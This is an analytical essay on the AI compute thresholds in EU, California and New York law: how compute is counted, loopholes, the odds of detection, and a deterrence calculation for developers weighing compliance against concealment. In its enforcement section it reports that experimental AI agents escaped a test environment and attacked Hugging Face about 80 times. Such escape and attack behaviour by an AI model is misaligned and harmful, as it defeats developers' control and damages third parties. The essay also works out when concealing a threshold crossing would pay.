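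The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the act, which makes it difficult for the Commission to call an estimate negligent if the developer followed them. Developers should check that they have the current version. The guidelines date from July 2025, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's client update, gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on the same subject.

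### When another company modifies the model

Companies often train a finished model further for their own purposes. The Commission considers such a company a provider, with a provider's duties, if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the changes used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, a third is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

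A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it should use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model. A company that passes the one-third mark when modifying a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model and has to notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large and said the rule was mainly meant to prepare for the future.

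The rule leaves a gap just above the threshold. Suppose one company trains the 11.1-trillion-token version and an unrelated company adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The resulting model has used about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The second company isn't a provider by this test, because it used less than a third of the original compute. The first company doesn't have to count compute that another company used for its own purposes. On a literal reading, neither company has to meet the systemic-risk duties for a model 30% over the threshold.

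The gap is narrower than it looks. If the second company was working on behalf of the first, its compute counts towards the first company's total. The one-third figure is also only indicative, so the Commission could find that a smaller modification changed the model significantly. But it would need evidence about what the modified model can do, which is harder to collect than a compute figure.

### How California and New York count

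California and New York now define a frontier model in almost the same words. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) both count integer and floating-point operations from the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) and other material modifications. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns that work after the first training run could therefore push a model over the threshold.

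The version of New York's law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered distillation, which the New York State Senate's text defined to include training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar capabilities. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run of 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million, which suggests that the clause would have covered distilled models at a tenth of the compute threshold. The amendments of March 2026 removed the clause, and California never had one. In both states, a developer can now distil a frontier model into a smaller one that uses far less than 10^26 operations and falls outside the definition.

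The old clause would have been hard to enforce in borderline cases, because the attorney general would have had to show where the training data came from and that the two models had similar abilities. A developer could have disputed both. But the clause gave developers a reason to keep records of what they distilled. Without the clause, the state laws have no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

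State law is also unclear about a model that passes from one company to another. The compute in a "frontier model" includes the original training run and any modifications a developer makes, so a company that adds 2% more compute to someone else's model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations may have made a frontier model. But a "frontier developer" is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, which suggests that only the company's own compute matters. A court would have to choose between these readings. On the second, two companies could together build a model above 10^26 without either becoming a frontier developer.

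The table compares how the rules treat the main ways a developer could end up below a compute line.

| Way of ending up below the line | EU, under the Commission's guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing some training until after release | Closed, because later training counts | Closed for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and material modifications |
| Training on privately generated data | Closed, because generating the data counts | Unclear, because the statutes don't mention it |
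| Distilling a larger model | Mostly open, because the parent's training doesn't count | Open, since New York dropped its clause |
| Merging separately trained models | Closed, because the training of each one counts | Unclear |
| Letting another company continue the training | Partly open, up to about a third of the original compute | Unclear, because the statutes can support two readings |
| Using more computation for each answer | Open | Open |

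Neither state prescribes a counting method or allows an error margin. New York could fill these gaps more easily, because the New York State Senate authorized a new office in the Department of Financial Services to make rules under the act. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The AGORA text requires it to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether others can verify that it does. But the department can only recommend that the legislature change the definitions.

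### What outsiders can estimate

Many companies do not publish the parameter counts, training data or chip-hours of their commercial models, so researchers have to estimate training compute from clues such as the size of a company's data centres or a model's test scores. The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a public database of AI models.

Epoch's results near another European line show that uncertain cases are common. The Commission generally treats a model above 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch had identified at least 201 models with that much compute and another 126 that possibly had it. More than a third of these 327 models were therefore uncertain cases. The count doesn't show how large the typical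 error is, or how much larger it gets when a developer publishes nothing.

Suppose a researcher learns that the example model's developer ran 4,000 H100 chips for exactly 79 days, which is far more than most companies disclose, but doesn't know the utilisation. If anything from 30% to 50% is plausible, the training compute lies between 0.81 × 10^25 and 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP. A researcher who has to guess the parameters and the tokens, and could be wrong about each by a factor of 1.5, gets a range from 0.48 × 10^25 to 2.43 × 10^25. Both ranges extend below the threshold, so neither can show that a model 8% over it has crossed. For a model at 6 × 10^25, even the wider error leaves a minimum of about 2.7 × 10^25, so the researcher could be confident that it crossed.

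### How large an excess a regulator can prove

An estimate that could be 5% too high has to exceed about 1.05 × 10^25 to rule out the possibility that the model is below the threshold. The estimate has to exceed 1.11 × 10^25 if it could be 10% too high, and 1.43 × 10^25 if it could be 30% too high. The example model's excess of 8% can therefore be proved only with records accurate to about 7%. A regulator would need logs from the developer or its cloud provider. A court might accept less than complete certainty, which would lower the required estimates somewhat.

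To impose a European fine, the Commission has to show intent or negligence as well as prove that the model crossed the threshold. A developer that estimated 10^25 and told nobody stayed within the margin if the true total was no more than 1.3 × 10^25. With logs accurate to 5%, the Commission would need a measured total of about 1.37 × 10^25 to show from the measurement alone that the estimate fell outside the margin. Below that, it needs evidence of what the developer believed, such as a training plan or a budget. In the example, a planning document that lists 150 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens would be enough, because the developer could easily have calculated the compute from those two figures.

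A small excess protects a developer that crossed the line by honest mistake much better than one that planned to cross it. A developer that planned to cross can exploit the margin only by keeping its real estimate out of its documents, which is hard to do because large training runs need detailed budgets that many people see. A state attorney general would have to persuade a judge which operations count, with no official method to rely on, but wouldn't have to overcome a 30% margin.

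A developer whose best estimate is slightly over the European threshold can also point to how small the excess is to help rebut the presumption. The European Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25, along with benchmark results, when judging whether the model is among the most advanced. That standard rises as the leading models improve, so this argument should be stronger in late 2026 than it was when the threshold was new. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold. Until the Commission raises it, each of those developers has to make this argument individually.

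A developer's argument for exempting its model must be about what the model can do. The Commission won't accept added safeguards as a reason to exempt a capable model. The duties still apply while the developer waits for an answer, so it must evaluate and secure the model during that time. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day it informs the developer, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

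## Estimating the chance of being found out and punished

A developer that crosses the threshold without reporting it has to pay only if the regulator notices the crossing, proves it and decides it deserves a penalty. The probability used to calculate the expected sanction is the product of these three chances, so if each were 50%, the developer would have a one-in-eight chance of paying. The regulator can demand the training logs that would prove a small excess, but it first needs a reason to suspect one.

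### How a regulator could learn of a crossing

Regulators mostly rely on developers to report themselves. A notification to the European Commission includes a compute figure, so an honest one reveals even a small excess unless rounding hides it. A developer that wants to hide the crossing won't send one. New York's registration portal, which opened in November 2026, has the same weakness, because a company that doesn't register as a large frontier developer may be below the threshold, mistaken about its status or hiding that it has crossed.

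California has no register. A developer identifies itself by publishing a report with each new frontier model. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, the report must include the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Training compute is not on the list of requirements, so even a developer that complies doesn't tell the state how far over the threshold it is. When the law was new, Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* noted that few companies had publicly disclosed passing 10^26, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had to rely on outside analysts to say which models were above it. Such estimates are far too rough to detect an excess of a few percent.

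The Commission's power to request information, under Article 91 of the AI Act, is much better suited to detecting small excesses. The Commission can calculate the total training compute from a developer's training logs, or just from its parameter and token counts. But it has to choose whom to ask and what to ask for, and a developer can fully answer questions about security or copyright without mentioning compute. If the Commission asks for the compute figure, the developer has to admit crossing the threshold or lie in writing, and the lie would be a separate ground for a fine.

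If the documents are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. An evaluation would probably not reveal a small excess, because tests measure what a model can do, and different amounts of compute can produce similar results. Evaluators with access to the model's weights could count the parameters exactly, but the weights do not record how many tokens the developer used. In the previous section's example, the number of tokens alone determined whether the model crossed the threshold. An evaluation could still hurt the developer, because the Commission can designate a capable model without proving that it crossed.

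A whistleblower could reveal an excess of any size, since the engineers who planned the run know the numbers. The Commission has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Customers and the public see only the finished product, so they are unlikely to know about a 5% excess. An engineer may not think such a small excess is worth risking a job over. In California, SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers, but at a company just over the threshold, whether an employee has that protection could depend on the same disputed count. The state's general whistleblower law helps, as it protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer broke the law.

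An auditor could also find a small excess by comparing computing bills with training logs, but one checking security or safety tests might never look at those records. The AI Act, SB 53 and the current RAISE Act don't require routine outside audits of compute, although several of the pending bills would require audits of some kind.

A developer just over the American threshold is at about ten times the European one. If it sells its model in Europe, it should already have given the European Commission a compute figure, and a state attorney general could demand a copy. It would therefore be harder for a developer at 1.05 × 10^26 operations to deny crossing California's threshold than for one at 1.05 × 10^25 to deny crossing Europe's.

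Commentators disagree about how much checking California's SB 53 allows. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the law empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. Both descriptions are fair, because the attorney general can investigate once he suspects something, but nobody routinely checks a developer that keeps quiet. A developer barely over the threshold gives him little reason for suspicion.

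A few percent of extra training compute leaves no traces on other people's computers, and even events that do leave such traces can stay hidden for a while. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them.

### Europe's first information requests

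The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and first used them later that month, to request information from providers. Of two accounts by lawyers, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because the 29th was a Saturday and the commissioner Henna Virkkunen was already describing the requests as that week's news on 26 August, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

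The Commission sent two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It went to companies the Commission hasn't named, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set covered copyright and training data and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Commission.

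The copyright requests show that some breaches are easy to detect, since an official can find the missing summaries by looking at company websites. A missing notification is harder to spot, because an official who doesn't know how much compute went into a model can't tell whether a notification was due.

It is unclear how binding the requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and Mondaq explains that companies may decline to answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems, though they risk a fine if they answer misleadingly. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply with an Article 91 request, so a model developer would be unwise to ignore the letter because of its title.

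No fine or formal model evaluation appears to have followed by early December, and the reported subjects of the requests do not include training compute. Four months without a fine is weak evidence of leniency, because the Commission took almost two years to fine the social network X after opening a case against it under another EU law, the Digital Services Act.

The Commission also still depends on what companies tell it. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. He said the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the act, so his objection may be about timing, but in both accounts the information came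 from OpenAI.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

New York has no enforcement record because its act isn't in force yet. The most advanced case in the US or the EU is in California and arose from the Hugging Face attack.

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, alleging in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

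The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. Neither the caption nor the complaint's first eight paragraphs cite SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under each of the laws in the caption. SB 53 could still be part of the unfair competition claim, as the statute whose breach makes a practice unlawful. The unlawful practices Bonta lists under that claim would show whether the case can be cited as enforcement of SB 53.

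He may have had a practical reason to prefer general law. SB 53 treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face attack. Another part of the definition covers models that deceive their developers, but it has its own conditions.

Bonta is asking the court for orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. He says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each incident as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every customer or every misleading statement, which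 would make the total far larger. However the court counts violations, the orders and lost profits could cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) includes a statement from OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri, who objected that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major lab has found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

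Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, a well-funded developer can resist subpoenas for weeks even when everyone knows that something went wrong. A developer that denies being over the threshold would have at least as much reason to resist a demand for its logs. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce the demand, but he would have to think an excess of a few percent was worth pursuing.

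### Penalties that ignore the compute line

Other plaintiffs are suing under general law, with claims that don't require anyone to count FLOP. Florida sued OpenAI in June for negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance, among other things (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under the Unfair Competition Law (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

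This increases the sanction a developer can expect for causing harm, whether its model is above or below the threshold. A company whose agents break into a hospital's network can face a nuisance claim whether its model used 0.95 × 10^26 operations or 1.05 × 10^26. Using 10% fewer operations would free the company from SB 53's duties but wouldn't protect it from that claim. So general law gives a developer a reason to test its models carefully, but hardly any reason to stay below the threshold.

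It also does little to punish a developer that crosses the threshold quietly and harms nobody. Bonta's case has a victim, a date and hundreds of misbehaving agents, all of which would be absent if a developer merely lacked a safety framework for a model trained with 1.05 × 10^26 operations. An attorney general would probably have to rely on SB 53 itself in that situation. If attorneys general learn that general law works well after a disaster, they may focus on disasters and leave the paperwork duties largely unenforced.

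Crossing the threshold does give a plaintiff more promises to compare with a developer's conduct. SB 53 requires large developers to publish statements about their precautions, while a company below the threshold may stay silent. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI misled the public rests on statements of this kind. The same statements give some protection to a developer that keeps its promises, since it can use them to show a court what it tested and when.

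General law also lets more people sue. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, but a private plaintiff that has lost money or property can bring an unfair-competition claim. The advocacy groups will have to show such a loss, and they are seeking court orders rather than penalties. Still, a developer can't assume it is safe because the attorney general is busy.

### What lowers the estimate

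The attorney general may well be busy. The OpenAI complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, and while they work on it they have less time for a developer that may have exceeded a threshold by 5%. That second case would also need technical staff, and in late 2025 Bonta's office was still planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

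Europe has more expertise to draw on, including a panel of 60 independent scientists. Its national authorities have been slow to organise, but this hardly affects enforcement against developers who cross the compute threshold, because the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly. The office still has to decide which companies to pursue, and it can prove that a training summary is missing more easily than it can prove a disputed compute count.

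Unsettled rules for counting compute further weaken a case against a developer. An analysis in Lawfare suggests that California may need to count a larger "teacher" model's compute towards the smaller model distilled from it, and notes that New York's attorney general will face the same questions. Until a state decides, a developer whose total depends on the answer can say that it chose a reasonable reading of the rules.

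Developers may also expect the federal government to override the state laws before anyone enforces them. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. Congress considered a ten-year ban on most state AI laws in 2025 and failed to pass it, but newer federal proposals, including Anthropic's draft, would also override some state laws. Companies can also challenge state laws in court. In December 2025 xAI sued to block another California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

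A developer can discount its chance of paying a penalty by the chance that the law is removed first. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of paying a penalty under SB 53 if the law stays in force, and a 40% chance that Congress or a court removes the law before then. Its chance of paying falls to 6%. This discount doesn't apply in Europe. In the US, it should be smaller if Congress lets states finish cases about past violations, and it could disappear if the federal replacement covers the same conduct with a daily penalty.

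Staggered start dates gave some developers a period without any risk of a fine. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could punish breaches. Models already on the European market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These delays are temporary, and a developer that never notified the Commission is still in breach when the Commission's powers begin. The delays should therefore matter little to developers that want to sell a model for several years.

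### Rough probabilities

None of the requests, subpoenas or lawsuits above concerns a developer accused of slightly exceeding a compute threshold and keeping quiet. We can't tell from the record whether nobody has done this or nobody has noticed, so any estimate of the chance of being caught has to come from judgement about the ways a crossing could be detected.

The table gives illustrative guesses for three developers that don't notify the Commission, over a three-year period in which their models cause no serious incident.

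| Developer | Commission notices | It proves a punishable breach | It imposes a fine | Chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% over after an honest miscount | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 5% over by plan | 15% | 60% | 50% | 4.5% |
| 500% over by plan | 90% | 95% | 70% | about 60% |

The developer that planned its 5% excess is a little easier to catch than the honest one, because its staff have something to report. It is also much easier to convict, because its planning documents show what it knew. Outside researchers can spot a sixfold excess on their own, which explains most of the gap between the last two rows. Someone who thinks engineers leak more readily might double the 15%, but that would raise the developer's chance of paying to only 9%.

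A serious incident would change the estimate much more. If the model broke into someone's network and investigators obtained the training records, the chance that the Commission noticed the 5% excess might rise from 15% to 90%. With the other guesses unchanged, the planner's chance of paying would rise from 4.5% to 27%. The Commission could get a similar increase without an incident by asking every developer with a model near 10^25 for its parameter and token counts.

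## Calculating whether staying below, complying or breaking the rule pays

A developer just over a compute threshold gains very little by breaking the rule, since it could train a slightly smaller model instead. Even a 4.5% chance of a fine could therefore deter it. To check, we have to express the gain and the risk in the same units.

### Becker's model

The economist Gary Becker published the standard method in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that paper, a person commits an offence if the benefit he expects from it exceeds what he could get by using his time and money in other ways. If the offence brings in Y, the punishment costs him f and the probability of conviction is p, he expects:

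EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

U converts a sum of money into how much the offender values it. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the formula reduces to Y − pf, so the offence pays if the gain is larger than the probability of punishment times its size. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974), first published in 1970, gives the example of a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, which deters about as much as a certain loss of $100.

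Deterrence also depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Becker shows that raising the fine by some percentage deters a risk-averse offender more than raising the probability of punishment by the same percentage, while the reverse holds for an offender who likes risk. Multiplying the fine by the chance of being fined therefore probably understates how much a startup fears a €15 million fine that could ruin it.

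A developer near a threshold has two lawful alternatives to the offence, so the comparison needs three quantities:

- A is the profit it loses by staying below the threshold.
- C is the cost of the duties if it crosses and complies.
- pS is the expected sanction if it crosses and ignores the duties, where S is the size of the sanction and p the probability of paying it.

The developer picks the smallest of the three, so it breaks the rule only if pS is smaller than both A and C. Contesting the classification doesn't need a fourth quantity, because the duties apply while the developer waits for an answer. For simplicity, the calculations below treat a dollar and a euro as equal.

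### What the smaller model loses

The example model has 150 billion parameters. Its developer planned to train it on 12 trillion tokens, which would put it 8% over the European threshold. Stopping at 11.1 trillion would keep it just under. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much worse the model would be.

Researchers measure this with loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. The best-known formula for predicting loss is named after Chinchilla, a model that Google DeepMind described in 2022. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the original work and got:

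loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.914 with 12 trillion tokens and 1.915 with 11.1 trillion, a difference of 0.001. The original 2022 coefficients give a difference of about 0.002. Under the refitted formula, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token falls from 14.75% to 14.73%, which is too small a change for any customer to notice.

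The third decimal place is unreliable. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the difficulties of estimating such formulas, describes the Chinchilla fitting method as widely used, but the original Chinchilla experiments used models much smaller than 150 billion parameters. *Skaling* (2026) found that a newer formula had about half the Chinchilla formula's error when predicting results within the range of a large set of training runs, but a much smaller advantage far outside that range.

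To convert the difference into money, suppose that a model's value rises in proportion to the reduction in its loss, and that the developer chose 12 trillion tokens because the last token was worth exactly what it cost. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the planned run costs $7.56 million, and stopping early saves $567,000. By the formula, the missing tokens are worth about $598,000. A is that value minus the saving, or about $31,000.

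This estimate is more robust than the loss figures because it depends on how quickly extra text stops helping and hardly at all on the level of the loss. The 2022 coefficients give $29,000. The amount would be low for any developer that has chosen its model's size sensibly, because the tokens it gives up were barely worth their cost. When the excess is small, A is roughly proportional to the square of the excess, so a developer that would otherwise be 1% over the threshold would lose only about $500 by staying below.

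The assumption that the last token was worth no more than it cost could be wrong. A developer that can't rent as many chips as it wants may stop while extra tokens are still worth twice what they cost, which would make A about $630,000. The developer also needs room for later fine-tuning, which counts towards the total. If it stopped at 10.5 trillion tokens to leave a reserve of about 5%, A would be about $90,000 under the original assumption.

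Research costs are large, but they don't raise A, because the developer spends that money whether its final training run uses 12 trillion tokens or 11.1 trillion. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) estimate in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that as much as 90% of a model's development cost comes before the final training run.

### What the duties cost

Published estimates of C are few and old. The most detailed, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), puts the cost at about €1 million for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, or 0.42% of the investment in the model. Roughly €480,000 of that pays five people for four months of internal evaluation. Another €138,000 goes to outside evaluators and €360,000 to documentation and quality management. For a model ten times larger, the total rises to only about €1.4 million.

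The true figure could be higher for several reasons. The Future Society costed the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, before the final text existed. The three items in its estimate leave out separate spending on protecting the model from theft and on reporting incidents. The Future Society also wanted stricter rules, and a low estimate supported that position. But it assumed San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation, which both raise the estimate.

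The amount, €1 million, is more informative than the percentage, which depends on the costs included in the calculation. The Future Society divides by an investment of €234 million, which includes buying the chips and paying staff for a year. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says only that training at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Measured against Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million for the final run, the same €1 million would be 14%.

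Other estimates cover different duties:

- *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* cites Germany's Federal Statistical Office, which expected a "high-risk" system, a separate category in the act, to cost roughly $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterwards.
- AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* reports an official estimate of 333 hours for complying with a proposed federal reporting rule, about two months' work for one person. AEI also asked three chatbots, whose answers for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. AEI concludes that officials underestimate such costs, but one of the three guesses was below the official figure, and a chatbot's guess is poor evidence of what a company will spend.

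Appenzeller and Perault, who write for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, call the costs of complying steep for startups but give no figure. Their firm invests in startups, so it has an interest in the answer. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, judged the draft's most demanding requirements mostly feasible for large companies. Both views could be right, since complying costs a small company about as much as a large one.

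The calculations below assume that C is €5 million, which is five times The Future Society's figure, to allow for security work and several years of updates. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly for its own reasons would have a much lower C, because only the added work counts.

### The probability a fine needs

We can use these figures to work out how likely a fine has to be before breaking the rule stops paying. Complying is cheaper than breaking the rule if p is larger than C divided by S. Staying below the threshold is cheaper than breaking the rule if p is larger than A divided by S.

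| Maximum sanction | Chance needed to make complying cheaper | Chance needed to make staying below cheaper, at 8% over |
|---|---|---|
| €15 million (EU, turnover up to €500 million) | 33% | 0.2% |
| €30 million (EU, turnover of €1 billion) | 17% | 0.1% |
| $1 million (California, one violation) | No probability is high enough | 31% |

The two columns differ widely for European law. If the developer could only comply or break the rule, deterring a breach would take a one-in-three chance of a fine, far more than the 4.5% guessed in the previous section for a developer that deliberately went 5% over. But the developer can also stay below the threshold for about €31,000, whereas a 4.5% chance of a €15 million fine costs €675,000 on average. Staying below is by far the cheapest option, so the sanction deters the breach without making the developer comply.

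That conclusion has a limited margin. If the extra tokens were worth twice their cost, A would be about €630,000, only just below the expected fine. The €15 million fine is also a maximum. If the Commission would fine a first offender with a harmless model only €1.5 million, the expected fine would drop to €67,500, which still exceeds €31,000 but would no longer deter the developer that values its last tokens more highly. A fine of €5 million or less could never make complying the cheaper choice, even if the fine were certain.

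California's law is a weaker deterrent just above its threshold. The compute threshold is ten times higher, so a model 8% over it costs ten times as much to train and A is about $310,000. For a single violation, the chance of the full $1 million penalty would have to be about 31% to outweigh that. If the duties cost $5 million, the state would have to impose the full penalty for at least five violations to outweigh them. New York's maximum penalty triples after the first violation, so three violations could cost $7 million. But the state duties are largely publishing and reporting, and may cost far less than $5 million. If they cost $500,000, a 50% chance of one full California penalty would be enough.

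### A developer that wants ten times the threshold

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. To get under the European threshold, it would have to cut both the parameters and the tokens to less than a third. The refitted formula predicts that this would add about 0.033 to the loss, 33 times as much as in the first example. By the same method, A comes to about €140 million. No plausible compliance cost would make staying below worthwhile for this developer, so it only has to choose between complying and breaking the rule.

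Detection is much more likely at this size. The previous section's guess was about 60% for a developer that deliberately exceeded the threshold sixfold, and a tenfold excess should be at least as easy to spot. At 60%, the expected fine is €9 million, more than the €5 million cost of the duties, so the developer complies.

The harder case is a developer planning 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which falls between the two. It would lose about €3.3 million by cutting its model to fit under the threshold. If it broke the rule instead, it could hope to escape notice, because an outside researcher whose estimates of the parameters and the tokens might each be wrong by a factor of 1.5 couldn't establish that the model had crossed. If the chance of a fine is 20%, which is a guess, the expected fine is €3 million.

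| Planned compute | Staying below (A) | Complying (C, assumed) | Guessed chance of a €15 million fine | Expected fine (pS) | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 × 10^25 | €0.03 million | €5 million | 4.5% | €0.7 million | Stay below |
| 2 × 10^25 | €3.3 million | €5 million | 20% | €3 million | Break the rule |
| 10^26 | about €140 million | €5 million | 60% | €9 million | Comply |

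The middle result is fragile, because it would change if the chance of a fine were 23%. But the pattern behind it makes sense. The further a model would be above the threshold, the more the developer gives up by staying below it. That loss grows quickly at first, while outsiders still can't tell whether the model crossed. So developers are probably most tempted to hide a crossing at one and a half to three times the threshold.

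A developer close to the threshold gives up little by staying below it, so a modest sanction is enough to deter crossing. But a small excess is also hard to prove, which lowers the expected sanction. In this model, the first effect is stronger for deliberate crossings. As the excess shrinks, the benefit of crossing (A) falls with the square of the excess, but the probability of a sanction (p) doesn't drop below a minimum, because a planning document or a whistleblower provides evidence as strong at 1% over the threshold as at 8%.

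If C is €5 million, the comparison also predicts that a law-abiding developer will shrink any model planned at up to about 2.25 times the threshold to just below it, because the lost performance is worth less than the duties cost. If C is €1 million, the developer will do so only for models planned at up to about 1.5 times the threshold. We should therefore expect few models in that range and a cluster just below 10^25.

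### After the model is finished

All of this assumes the developer chooses before training starts. A developer that planned to use 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP and later finds from its logs that it used 1.06 × 10^25 can no longer choose to stay below the threshold, because it can't remove computation from a finished model.

If the developer saved a usable copy of the model from before training crossed the threshold, it can go back to that copy, but it must repeat the final stages of training with less compute and test the result again. If it has no usable copy, staying below means training a new model for about $7 million and releasing it months late. A is then larger than C, and the developer has to choose between paying €5 million for the duties and keeping quiet.

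Keeping quiet is cheaper on these numbers. Because the developer now knows it has crossed the threshold, its chance of being fined is closer to the 4.5% for a deliberate crosser than to the 0.5% for a developer that never noticed, and its expected fine is at most about €675,000. A law that deters a planned crossing of 8% may therefore fail to make a developer report an accidental one of 6%. The developer's cheapest remedy is to track its compute during training and stop before it crosses the threshold.

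### A flat penalty and the developer already over

A developer that has crossed the threshold without telling anyone still has to decide how far past it to go. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well take $5,000.

The AI Act's flat maximum fine provides no marginal deterrence either, so only the chance of punishment or the Commission's discretion over the amount can restrain developers.

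The chance of punishment does give developers some reason to avoid larger violations. Stigler notes that governments pursue larger crimes more tenaciously, which makes them more likely to catch the offender. In the table above, the expected fine grows from €0.7 million to €9 million although the maximum fine stays the same. The expected fine can't keep growing this way, because p can't exceed 100%. Once the Commission is almost certain to notice a model, making it ten times larger adds little to the developer's expected fine.

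Shavell (1992), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, shows that when sanctions rise more steeply with harm, people who will offend whatever the law threatens are encouraged to choose a less harmful offence. This result holds only if the authorities are equally likely to catch every offence. If they can direct their efforts at particular offences, the best sanctions are equal, and differences in the chance of being caught steer these people towards less harmful offences instead.

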